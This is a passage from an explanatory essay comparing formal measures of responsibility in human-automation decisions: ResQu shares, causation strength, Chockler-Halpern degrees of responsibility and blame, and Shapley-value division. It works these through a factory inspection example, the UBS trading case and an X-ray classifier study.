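| Perfect eyesight, ignores the light | 55% | 1,000 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | −200 |

The perfect inspector is also a counterexample to half of the second proposition. If the classifier stays at 2.3 while her d′ grows without limit, R tends to zero, but her share tends to 55 percent, not 100. In general it tends to

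1 − I(T;Y)/H(T)

where T is the true state of the part, H(T) is the uncertainty about it, and I(T;Y) is the information that the light gives about it. This limit is 89 percent for a classifier with a d′ of 1 and 36 percent for one with a d′ of 3. The proof correctly shows that the operator stops using the verdict, but it doesn't follow that her choice is statistically independent of it. The limit does reach 1 if R shrinks because the classifier gets worse, since a useless classifier no longer tracks the truth.

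The mistake would not have shown up in Douer and Meyer's graphs. They stop at a d′ of 3, so the ratio of the classifier's d′ to the operator's can be one third or less only if the classifier's d′ is at most 1. A classifier that poor agrees with the operator only slightly more often than chance.

The same overlap casts doubt on their explanation of why two inaccurate parties leave the operator a larger share than two accurate ones. In the factory, the share is 69 percent when both have a d′ of 1 and 47 percent when both have a d′ of 2.3. If the inspector ignored the light in both cases, her share would still drop by about the same 22 points, from 99 to 77 percent, because accurate parties are usually both right and so mostly agree. Her cutoffs also don't suggest that she relies on an accurate light much more than on an inaccurate one, since they are 0.85 standard deviations from the midpoint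 in the accurate pair and 0.81 in the inaccurate pair.

Douer and Meyer could reply that the score measures only the operator's unique share, which is what she adds beyond the classifier. Then 55 percent is a sensible score for the perfect inspector, because the factory could have got many of her decisions from the classifier alone, and a manager deciding whether to keep a human inspector might want to know how many. But a unique share isn't the same as causal responsibility. If the factory ships a cracked part and someone asks who caused that, it doesn't help to say that the classifier, which she never consulted, would have made the same choice. The limit of 1 is wrong whether the score measures unique share or causal responsibility.

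The operator who tosses a coin has 100 percent of the causal responsibility, because her tosses alone decide which parts the factory scraps. However, Douer and Meyer also propose this number as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is. They assume that meaningful involvement requires some causal responsibility, which is plausible, but the coin-tosser has all of it and her involvement is worthless. The model's predictions avoid this case by assuming a rational operator, whereas a share calculated from a real log does not rule it out. In later work, Douer and Meyer added a separate score for how reasonable the operator's action was in a single past event, which the long-run share does not measure.

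Part of the difficulty is that the log records only the light's colour and the inspector's choice. If the factory also recorded which parts were defective, an analyst could check whether the inspector rejected defective parts more often after red than after green, and then do the same for intact parts. If her evidence is unrelated to the classifier's, an inspector who ignores the light will reject parts in each group at the same rate after red as after green, however good her eyesight.

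### Causation strength

That comparison is close to what philosophers and statisticians call causation strength, or causal strength: how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. They have proposed several formulas. The simplest is a difference between two probabilities,

P(E | do C) − P(E | do not-C)

where E is the effect, C is the cause, and "do" means that someone brings C about or prevents it, instead of merely observing whether it happened. In the factory, an experimenter would set the lamp to red or green by hand, without telling the inspector, and record how often she rejected the part.

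An inspector who ignores the light rejects defective parts equally often under red and green, so the light's strength is zero, whether she has perfect eyesight or tosses a coin. An inspector with a d′ of 1 who makes the best use of the better classifier rejects 99.3 percent of defective parts under a red light and 7.4 percent under a green one, a difference of 92 percentage points. The difference is also 92 points for intact parts. For an inspector with a d′ of 2.3, it is 36 points. This measure ranks the two attentive inspectors in the order one would expect from their human shares, and it isn't distorted by the agreement between two parties who are both usually right.

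Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, based a model of human responsibility on causation strength. They wanted it to cover events in which a person makes a series of decisions as circumstances change, which the ResQu model excludes by assuming fixed probabilities. For example, someone watching an unidentified aircraft approach may classify it several times, and each judgement starts from the one before. Saad and Meyer apply their model to a yes-or-no classification of this kind and derive the person's causal responsibility from how much the automation influences her.

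They find that automation influences a person significantly only when it is highly sensitive and she is not too sensitive herself. Someone who is very good at the task is unlikely to change her initial position, however good the automation is.

A person's sensitivity can also change during the event. Saad and Meyer note that fatigue can lower it, and that both the automation's influence and the person's responsibility are sensitive to such changes. They call the result a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator may begin a shift with real influence over the outcome and lose most of it by the end, even though her job description and the machine have not changed.

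The ResQu model has a similar slope even for single decisions. In new calculations with the better classifier, the best possible inspector's share is 47 percent at a d′ of 2.3, 42 percent at 2.0, 31 percent at 1.5, 12 percent at 1.0 and 3 percent at 0.75. An inspector who starts the day with high sensitivity therefore loses little of her share if her sensitivity drops slightly, but one who starts at 1.5 loses nearly all of it if her sensitivity halves.

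These figures assume that she knows how tired she is and defers to the light more as she tires. Suppose instead that she doesn't notice. Her impressions of length become twice as erratic, which halves her d′ from 1.5 to 0.75, but she keeps judging parts against the same two lengths as in the morning. Her share then rises from 31 to 69 percent because her choices are harder to predict from the light. The light's causation strength falls from 69 points to about 45, so it does influence her less, just when she most needs it. This is worse for the factory than the cliff. A manager who watched only the human share would think she was becoming more involved as the shift wore on.

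In a talk, Saad (2024) described an online experiment in which 120 participants made a series of classifications and rated their own responsibility for the outcomes. The model could generally predict their responsibility, but there were systematic deviations because of how participants perceived their own sensitivity and the automation's. Some overestimated how much they had contributed.

Saad also reported what he called "first decision stickiness". *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment. Participants mostly made up their minds at the first stage, and they typically took longer to decide when they had the aid. They largely followed the rules of good decision-making, but they relied on how accurate the aid seemed, which was not always how accurate it was. If people decide this early, their sensitivity at the first stage may matter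 more than any later decline, and a classifier that gives its best evidence late may have little effect.

An early choice can also affect the outcome indirectly, by changing what others do afterwards. An operator who dismisses the first warning may lead a colleague to stop checking. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) starts with the total effect of one agent's action on a particular outcome, then divides that effect among the agents and the features of the environment through which it passed. The colleague's later behaviour therefore gets its own score.

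## The human share of one past decision

An accident investigator wants to know about one decision, but the long-run share describes thousands. Entropy depends on how often each result occurs, and a single decision has no frequencies. Years of records would not solve the problem, because they would only show the inspector's average share. An inspector who nearly always follows the light has a low average share, but the accident may have happened on one of the rare occasions when she overruled it because of what she saw.

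Douer and Meyer proposed two measures for a single past decision. The first compares how much the operator's own observation and the classifier's output contributed to the information behind the decision. The second scores how reasonable her action was, given that information. Douer and Meyer excluded cases in which the machine acted alone, because the human contribution is then zero.

### The inspector's share of the information

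Douer and Meyer's numerical example is abstract, but it fits the factory. One part in five is defective. The classifier has a d′ of 2.0 and the inspector a d′ of 1.5. A correct decision earns 10 points, scrapping an intact part loses 10, and shipping a defective one loses 20. (They once print this last payoff as 20, but they calculate with −20.) The light turns red for 69 percent of defective parts and 7 percent of intact ones. One day it turns red for a part that looks very short to the inspector. She ships the part, which turns out to be defective.

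Her observation has a value of −1.5. Douer and Meyer set zero at the average intact part here, so the part looks 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the average intact part and 3 shorter than the average defective one. Their first paper on the model, like the cutoffs given earlier, sets zero midway between the two averages, which would put the same part at −2.25.

By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance that the part is defective is 72 percent given the red light alone. It is 1 percent given her observation alone, because an intact part is about 29 times as likely as a defective one to look that short. It is 8 percent given both.

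Her share depends on which of the first two estimates lies closer to the combined one. Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two probability distributions, P and Q, with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

D(P,Q) = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)] )

In this example, x is either "defective" or "intact". Each sum is the information lost by using the average in place of one of the distributions. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. The inspector's share is then

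D(both, light alone) / [D(both, light alone) + D(both, observation alone)]

Her share is 0 if her observation adds nothing to the light, because the numerator is then zero, and 1 if the light adds nothing to her observation.

The average of 8 and 72 percent is 40 percent. The two sums are 0.38 and 0.30 bits, and half their total is 0.34. The square root of that, 0.58, is the distance between 8 and 72 percent. The distance between 8 and 1 percent is 0.16. Her share is therefore 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79 percent when calculated from the unrounded distances. She provided most of the information, although the classifier is better at the job. The ResQu formula gives an ideal inspector with these settings a long-run share of about 42 percent.

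An inspector with better eyesight can have a smaller share in a single case. Suppose the light is red and the part looks 1.5 standard deviations longer than the average intact part. For an inspector with a d′ of 1.5, that is how long an average defective part looks, and her share is about 30 percent. For an inspector with a d′ of 3, that length is midway between the intact and defective averages, so it provides no evidence either way and her share is zero.

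The figure of 79 percent also depends on the choice of distance. Douer and Meyer take the square root because the result behaves like an ordinary distance, in that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Without the root, her share would be 93 percent. Another method is to compare the strength of the evidence. The red light multiplies the odds of a defect by about 10, and her observation divides them by about 29. Such evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, where her part of the total is 59 percent. All three calculations give her more than half, but an inquiry should not attach much meaning to the exact number.

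A more serious limitation is that the share measures how much the inspector's observation should have mattered, which may differ from how much it did. Douer and Meyer call the measure normative because it assumes that she combined the two sources perfectly. The calculation would still give 79 percent if she had never looked at the light or had misread it as green.

### How reasonable the choice was

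The second measure uses the combined estimate to calculate the expected payoff, U, of each action. With an 8 percent chance of a defect, shipping the part is worth 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points, and scrapping it is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4.

A strict rule would call the better action right and the other wrong, even if they differed by a hundredth of a point. To avoid this, Douer and Meyer use the softmax function, which economists use to model choices that are somewhat unpredictable. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^U. The reasonableness of an action a is its probability divided by that of the best action, a*, which simplifies to

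e^U(a) / e^U(a*) = e^−[U(a*) − U(a)]

Shipping the part was the best action, so it scores 1. Scrapping it would have been 16 points worse and scores about one ten-millionth. The inspector made the right choice given the evidence but was unlucky.

The score depends on the unit used to measure payoffs. Douer and Meyer describe a near-tie in which the two actions have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, so the slightly worse one scores 0.78. Their payoffs differ by about a quarter of a point. If a factory counted in dimes instead of dollars, all the payoffs would be multiplied by ten, the difference would grow to 2.4 points, and the score would fall to about 0.09, making the same decision look far less reasonable.

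The payoffs in the example happen to be ten times those in the laboratory factory. The next table shows new calculations using both sets of payoffs for four parts, all with a red light.

| Length she sees | Chance of a defect | Her share of the information | Reasonableness of shipping | The same, with laboratory payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 8% | 79% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 45% | 38% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
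| 0.75 | 72% | 0% | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 99% | 64% | practically 0 | 0.05 |

With either set of payoffs, she should scrap any part that is more than 40 percent likely to be defective. The unit cannot change which action is best, but it determines how large a penalty the other one receives. Shipping the part in the second row therefore looks like a bad mistake in one column and an understandable one in the next.

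It seems better to report the expected loss itself. Shipping the second part gives up 2.7 of the example's points, and a reader who knows what a point is worth can judge whether that is a lot. An analyst could instead set the scale by studying how often experienced inspectors choose the worse action at various gaps, but the more careless those inspectors were, the more reasonable everyone's mistakes would look.

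### What the inspector saw

Both measures require the value of the operator's observation, which an investigator rarely has. Douer and Meyer say they added the second measure partly because we usually see what people did and not the probabilities they had in mind. But the second measure's expected payoffs come from the same combined estimate, so it has the same problem. Measuring the part again would show its true length but not how long it looked to her at the time.

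Without knowing what the inspector observed, the investigator can only work out how often such a loss would be reasonable. With the example's settings, an ideal inspector overrules a red light when the part looks more than about 0.15 standard deviations shorter than the average intact one. About 5 percent of defective parts look that short. The probability that an inspector who shipped a flagged, defective part was careless also depends on how often she is careless, so the 5 percent figure alone does not make it 95 percent.

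Suppose the inspector makes the best use of the classifier's light for 19 parts in 20, but forgets to look at it for the other one and relies on her own eyes. Of the flagged, defective parts she ships, she should have scrapped only about 29 percent on the evidence available. The other 71 percent would be bad luck. The first share would be higher for an inspector who forgot more often, so the investigator needs to know about her habits as well as the accident.

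### The warnings at UBS

Douer and Meyer introduce their measures with a real case. In September 2011, the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London, had lost $2.3 billion through unauthorized trading. Its chief executive resigned ten days later, and the two heads of its equities business resigned in October. Flinders, in *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti*, quotes a memo in which the interim chief executive acknowledged that the bank's systems had detected unauthorized or unexplained activity and that the bank had not investigated it sufficiently.

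Douer and Meyer ask whether people should have to resign whenever they ignored a warning and something went wrong. They suggest that one could assess the decision to ignore the warning using the system's error rates, the employees' own ability to detect fraud and the payoffs of each action. Judging by the regulators' findings, this would be difficult because the case did not consist of one person overruling one alarm.

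Some warnings went to the wrong people. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, UBS's supervision software sent reports of late, cancelled and amended fund trades to a manager who no longer supervised Adoboli's desk. The equivalent reports for futures did not work until 26 August, less than three weeks before the discovery, and then went only to the desk's own traders. *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss regulator FINMA, adds that the former manager nevertheless acknowledged the warnings he received.

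Other warning signs did reach people who should have acted. The desk exceeded its risk limits four times in June and July. FINMA found that on one of these occasions Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position far above his limit. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. Junior staff who checked the desk's trades expected many discrepancies, and the FSA concluded that this was why they did not investigate further.

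Each of these people may have had only weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one desk in a thousand hides unauthorized trading, and that each of three unrelated warnings is ten times as likely on such a desk as on an honest one. Someone who sees one warning should put the chance of unauthorized trading at 1 percent, and someone who sees all three should put it at 50 percent. FINMA found that the bank's control functions did not combine their information into an overall picture. Several people could therefore be judged reasonable even though the bank as a whole acted unreasonably. That doesn't excuse everyone, since FINMA also found some of the explanations that staff accepted implausible.

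The score also depends on whose payoffs go into the calculation. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs the operator associates with each result, and they note that bank employees may fear for their reputation or their supervisor's trust if they act on a fraud alert. The FSA observed that some staff who were supposed to check the traders hoped to work alongside them. If such an employee expects a challenge to hurt his career, ignoring a discrepancy could score 1 by his own payoffs. An inquiry into whether he did his duty should instead use the bank's payoffs, and perhaps the public's.

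Neither measure can determine whether the resignations were justified. In UBS's *Sergio P. Ermotti named Group CEO on an interim basis* (2011), the chairman said that the departing chief executive felt a duty to take responsibility for the incident. When the heads of equities left, UBS (2011) announced that they were taking overall responsibility for managing the business. Both statements concern role responsibility and do not describe a warning that any of the three had personally seen and dismissed, leaving no observation or choice to enter into the formulas.

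### A large share without blame

In the factory example, the inspector has a 79 percent share of the information and a reasonableness score of 1. Her observation also changed the decision. If she had seen only the red light, she should have scrapped the part, which would have prevented the loss. She therefore contributed a great deal to a bad outcome, but if her estimate and her payoffs were sound, her choice did not fall short of any standard of care. She deserves no blame on Porter and colleagues' account.

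The part in the third row of the table looks midway between the two averages, so its length provides no evidence and her share of the information is zero. If she ships it despite the red light and it proves defective, she has overruled a good warning for no reason. She is much more to blame than in the original example, even though her share has fallen from 79 percent to zero. A court that used this share to divide damages by fault would hold her less liable in the case where she is more to blame.

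Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also object to blaming people in proportion to their contribution. They consider a classifier that decides clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a person. If the person working alone would have avoided a bad outcome, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible. If she would have made the same mistake, they hold her responsible when the case was referred to her, and the AI and the designer responsible when it was not.

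This rule would hold the inspector responsible for the very short part, since she decided the case and would also have shipped the part without the classifier. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin describe such an outcome as inevitable and beyond the abilities of both parties. But the classifier was right about this part, though the inspector had good reason to think it was wrong. Unlike the reasonableness score, their rule doesn't take that reason into account.

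That score is also incomplete, because it covers only her final choice and treats her information as given. If she could have measured the part on a gauge in a few seconds before shipping it, an investigator should ask why she didn't. The investigator could add "measure again" to the list of possible actions and calculate its expected payoff like the others. Shipping the part at once might then no longer be the best action, and an inspector with a perfect score on the original list could deserve some blame.

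## Measures based on what would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "the factory would have kept the part if the light had been green". Computer scientists have built several measures of responsibility on counterfactuals, and an investigator can apply them to a single decision. The simplest requires knowing what each party did and how the factory combined their verdicts, but it doesn't require an estimate of the length the inspector perceived the part to be.

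### Degree of responsibility

Under the simplest counterfactual test, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when more factors are present than the outcome required. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a candidate who wins a vote 11–0. He would still have won if any one voter had switched, so by this test nobody's vote caused his victory.

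Their solution is to count how far each vote was from being decisive. If five of the other ten voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and the remaining vote would have decided it. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party in question. Each of the eleven voters therefore scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is zero for everyone on the winning side, so each of the six scores 1 and the five losing voters score 0.

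The full definition also covers backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and hers gets there first. His rock never touches the bottle, but it would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Under the definition, we test his throw while holding the lack of contact fixed, so he scores 0. If the rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break the bottle, each child scores 1/2.

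The next table applies the measure to an intact part that the factory wrongly scraps.

| How the factory decides | Classifier | Inspector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must vote to reject, and both do | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One vote is enough, and both vote to reject | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The inspector decides, and she follows the red light | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, either party could have saved the part by voting the other way. In the second, one vote would have had to change before the other mattered. In the third, the operator would have accepted the part if the light had been green, and she could also have accepted it when the light was red.

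In the first row, each party gets the full score because both failed to stop the factory from scrapping a good part. This may seem harsh, since requiring two votes protects good parts best, but the score applies only when the factory does scrap one.

Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on that party. The outcome can depend completely on two parties at once, so the scores need not add up to 1. A manager who read the inspector's 1 as "100 percent of the responsibility" would wrongly conclude that none was left for the people who built the classifier.

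Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use these degrees to investigate accidents involving AI planners, robots and human supervisors, and they state that the degrees are not shares. Their method labels a party that merely passes on what it received as a "conduit". An inspector who follows every red light would be a conduit, which distinguishes her from the source of the mistake even though both score 1. The method scores a failure to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a required halt, like any other cause. Its final report lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that someone broke a rule but the breach made no difference.

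Before reporting a cause, Du and Chen's software reruns the incident without that cause to check that the outcome becomes less likely. The check is exact only if every component behaves identically each time. A human inspector can't be relied on to do so, especially if she remembers the accident, so what she would have done otherwise can only be estimated.

### Choosing the model

The score also depends on what the analyst treats as changeable. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) points out that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. He regards this as an advantage because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better.

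Suppose the scrapped part looked so long that the inspector would have rejected it whichever colour the light showed. If the analyst treats the part's apparent length as fixed, the light made no difference and scores 0. If the analyst allows the length to vary, the light scores 1/2, because one change, to a middling length, would have made it decisive. The first model seems better for asking what went wrong with this part, and the second for asking whether the light is a danger to other parts. If the inspector never looks at the light, it scores 0 in both models. In the ResQu model, by contrast, her agreement with the classifier still lowers her own share.

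The count also ignores how large each change is. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (October 2026) weights responsibility by the distance between the alternative and what actually happened. On such a measure, an inspector who rejected a part barely longer than her cutoff would score higher than one who rejected a part far longer than it, because a smaller change would have led her to accept the part.

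Two papers use a stricter test. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Both papers base this on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the idea that a responsible person could have done otherwise. (Frankfurt formulated it in order to argue against it.)

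When the factory requires two votes, both parties pass this test, since either could have blocked the rejection. When the inspector makes the final decision, only she passes, because the classifier can't stop her from rejecting a part. When one vote is enough and both vote to reject, neither passes, which leaves a responsibility gap, although Chockler and Halpern would give each party a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* finds a similar gap when a president fails to authorize a retaliatory nuclear strike, since no single person could have guaranteed that the strike would happen. The strict test identifies who had a veto, but it is less suitable for assigning blame, because two people who each do something sufficient for a harm would both escape blame.

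### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility is calculated from all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to have when she acts. The analyst multiplies the probability of each situation the person considers possible by her degree of responsibility in it, then adds the results.

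In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fired them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the inspector has no evidence of her own about a part, sees a red light that is right 82 percent of the time, and rejects the part. If it is defective, there is no wrong rejection for her to be responsible for. If it is intact, her degree of responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame for a wrong rejection is therefore

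0.82 × 0 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.18

This stays at 0.18 after the part proves to be intact, because it is based on what she knew when she clicked.

An analyst can also calculate the inspector's degree of blame from the beliefs she should have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. It is high by the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. In the factory example, the technician crossed two wires, so the red light came on for parts the classifier had judged intact. Those judgements are right about 91 percent of the time. If the technician left a note about the wires on the bench and the inspector didn't read it, her degree of blame for rejecting a part is 0.18 by the beliefs she had and 0.91 by those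 she should have had.

"Blame" is a misleading name for this measure. With the wires in order, the inspector did the best she could by following the red light, but her degree of blame is still 0.18. If she had accepted the part, her degree of blame for shipping a defective one would have been 0.82. Whatever she chose, at least one of these figures would have been above zero. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral questions seem to require both.

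### Blameworthiness and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They first calculate how much more likely the person's action, a, made the outcome than another action, a′, would have:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce this difference if the alternative would have cost her more. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

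δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))]/N

where c is the expected cost of an action and N, which must be larger than any of the costs, determines how much cost counts as an excuse. A very large N makes cost almost irrelevant. The person's overall score is the highest she gets when the analyst compares her action with each alternative in turn.

The result depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. If the outcome is "an intact part is scrapped", the inspector who followed the red light scores 0.18, because accepting the part would have ruled that out. But accepting it would also have carried an 82 percent risk of shipping a defective part. If the outcome is "a wrong decision of either kind", her choice had an 18 percent chance of producing it and accepting the part had an 82 percent chance, so δ and her blameworthiness are both zero.

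Suppose she had a perfect gauge that takes one minute to use, and the analyst sets N at ten minutes. Measuring the part would have reduced the chance of a wrong decision from 18 percent to zero, so she scores 0.18 × 9/10, or about 0.16. With N at two minutes, she would score 0.09. The formula makes explicit how much the time needed to measure the part excuses her, but someone still has to choose N.

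For an inspector who follows every light and has no evidence of her own, the measures give very different scores.

| Measure | Question it answers | Inspector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human share | How uncertain are her choices, over many parts, to someone who knows the colour of the light? | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | How close did this rejection come to depending on her? | 1 |
| Degree of blame | How much responsibility for a wrong rejection should she have expected when she clicked? | 0.18 |
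| Blameworthiness for a wrong decision | How much could she have reduced the risk, allowing for the cost? | 0 without a gauge, 0.16 with one |

These figures are consistent with one another. An inquiry into whether she did her job properly should use the last figure, and should include the gauge only if she had access to it.

Blameworthiness scores can be too low when several people can each bring about the same harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects that ten others will overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference to the probability that the fish will be lost. Every fisherman therefore scores close to zero, even though together they destroyed the stock.

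Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, rejects a test based only on whether another action would have made the outcome less likely. If two assassins fire at once, each certain that the other will, neither raises the probability of the victim's death, so by that test neither is responsible. He therefore holds a person whose action caused the outcome responsible if another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made that person less likely to be its cause.

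Suppose one vote is enough to scrap a part. The inspector sees a red light, which is already enough, and adds her own vote to reject. The risk of a wrong rejection is 18 percent whether or not she votes, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score is zero. But by abstaining, she would have reduced the risk of causing a wrong rejection herself from 18 percent to zero. If the part is intact, Beckers's definition therefore makes her responsible to degree 0.18α. The weight α sets how much being a cause matters when she made no difference to the risk, and Beckers leaves its value open. There seems to be little reason for α to be large when her vote changes nothing about the part.

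### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern begin with the group instead. Its blameworthiness is how much its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, discounted for the burden of doing so. As a group, the fishermen bear little blame if they share no language, because coordination is then very difficult, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing.

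Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's total among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to share out the benefits of cooperation. It is the only method that meets their three conditions: the individual scores must add up to the group's total, renaming the members must not change anyone's score, and a member who contributes at least as much to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another must score at least as high in the first. A member's Shapley value is the average amount the member adds on joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

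Suppose a careless inspector alone would add 2 percentage points to a factory's error rate and a poor classifier alone would add 4. Together they add 12, because each would otherwise have caught many of the other's mistakes. The two orders give these results.

| | Inspector adds | Classifier's supplier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector first | 2 | 10 |
| Supplier first | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 |

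Six of the 12 points arise only when both parties fail, and the Shapley value splits these equally.

Friedenberg and Halpern count what a group could have prevented instead of what its failures added, but the result here is the same if costs are ignored. Careful inspection alone would have prevented 8 points of error, and a good classifier alone would have prevented 10. Holding each party responsible for all the error it could have prevented would therefore assign 18 points, when only 12 occurred. The Shapley value gives the two parties shares that add up to 12.

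The burden of each remedy can change the division. Suppose a better classifier would have required no extra resources, but careful inspection was so slow that the analyst halves the score for any remedy that includes it. The inspector alone now scores 4 instead of 8, and the supplier alone still scores 10. The best remedy for the two together is to improve only the classifier, which also scores 10, because improving both would score 6, half of the original 12. The Shapley value then gives the inspector 2 points and the supplier 8. The inspector's better excuse has raised the supplier's share, even though the classifier is the same.

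A member's share can also rise while the group's total falls. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven votes down a bill that all its members wanted to pass. One member who voted no believed that lobbying colleagues would work fairly well. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. Another member who voted no thought lobbying would be less effective. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is lower, at 0.317, but her own is higher, at 0.079. A member's own vote may matter more when the group can do less by lobbying.

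In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley value to events that involve chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Both would have failed, and the cars would have crashed anyway, with probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88, the probability that braking would have prevented the crash, and assign 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to stop it.

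By the same reasoning, if two inspectors don't bother to look at a part, the sharp-eyed one would be more responsible than the short-sighted one. That seems right if both had a duty to look. But it would be a mistake to apply this reasoning to two inspectors who looked carefully, because neither failed to do anything that could have prevented the error.

The Shapley value splits a total fairly among people, once everyone agrees that it should be split. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper rejected that premise for some cases. He compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of the ingredients and can't be divided among them.

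### Classifiers that pass on doubtful cases

The next table shows who is responsible for each kind of error in the scheme that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose for classifiers that refer doubtful cases to a person. An error is inevitable if a person working without the AI would also have made it, and a case is flagged if the classifier referred it for human review.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
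| Avoidable | AI and designer of the flagging rule | AI and designer of the flagging rule |
| Inevitable | Human | AI and designer of the flagging rule |

They tried the scheme on 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network acted as the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The simple network estimated the probability of pneumonia for each X-ray, decided the case itself if the estimate was high or low enough, and otherwise passed it to ResNet-18.

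An F1 score combines the fraction of alarms that are right with the fraction of pneumonia cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The stronger network alone scored 0.896, and the combined system scored 0.831. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin treat this drop as the blameworthiness of introducing the system and allow a discount for the time it saves. The system's errors included 73 avoidable ones and 85 inevitable ones, of which it had flagged only 2. The "doctor" is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and the AI and the designer for the other 156.

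More than half of those 156 are errors that the stand-in doctor would have made too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin concede that holding the AI and the designer responsible for these may seem counterintuitive, since flagging them would have changed nothing, but argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a human might help.

The comparison with a human working alone does not affect who answers for an unflagged error, because both boxes in the right-hand column of the table are the same. It can affect only flagged cases, and in the X-ray study it had no effect there either. The stand-in doctor judged referred images just as it would have if it had been working alone, so every flagged error was inevitable. The scheme therefore gave the same result as a simple rule that whoever made the decision answers for it.

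Chockler and Halpern's measure gives that simple rule some support. On this measure, the classifier's verdict in an unflagged case has a degree of responsibility of 1, because a different verdict would have prevented the error. The decision not to flag the case has a degree of 1/2 even if the human would also have been wrong, because it would have been decisive with one change, namely that the human got the case right. The rule also avoids a bad incentive. A hospital could reduce its supplier's responsibility by hiring worse doctors if designers didn't answer for errors that the human reviewers would also have made.

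When the designer sets the thresholds, she can't tell which of the classifier's mistakes a doctor would catch. In the study, the stand-in doctor would have caught 73 of the 156 unflagged errors, or 47 percent. It would be odd to blame the designer for those 73 and excuse her for the other 83 if she took the same risk with all of them.

But this argument supports treating the two groups alike, not blaming the designer for both. Suppose a classifier decides 1,000 clear cases and gets 20 wrong. A doctor would have corrected 10 of the 20 but made 15 new mistakes among the other 980. Referring all 1,000 cases would have added five errors and used up the doctor's time, so the designer was right not to refer them. The scheme still holds the designer responsible for all 20 errors. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin allow for saved time when they judge the system as a whole, but not when they assign responsibility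 for individual errors.

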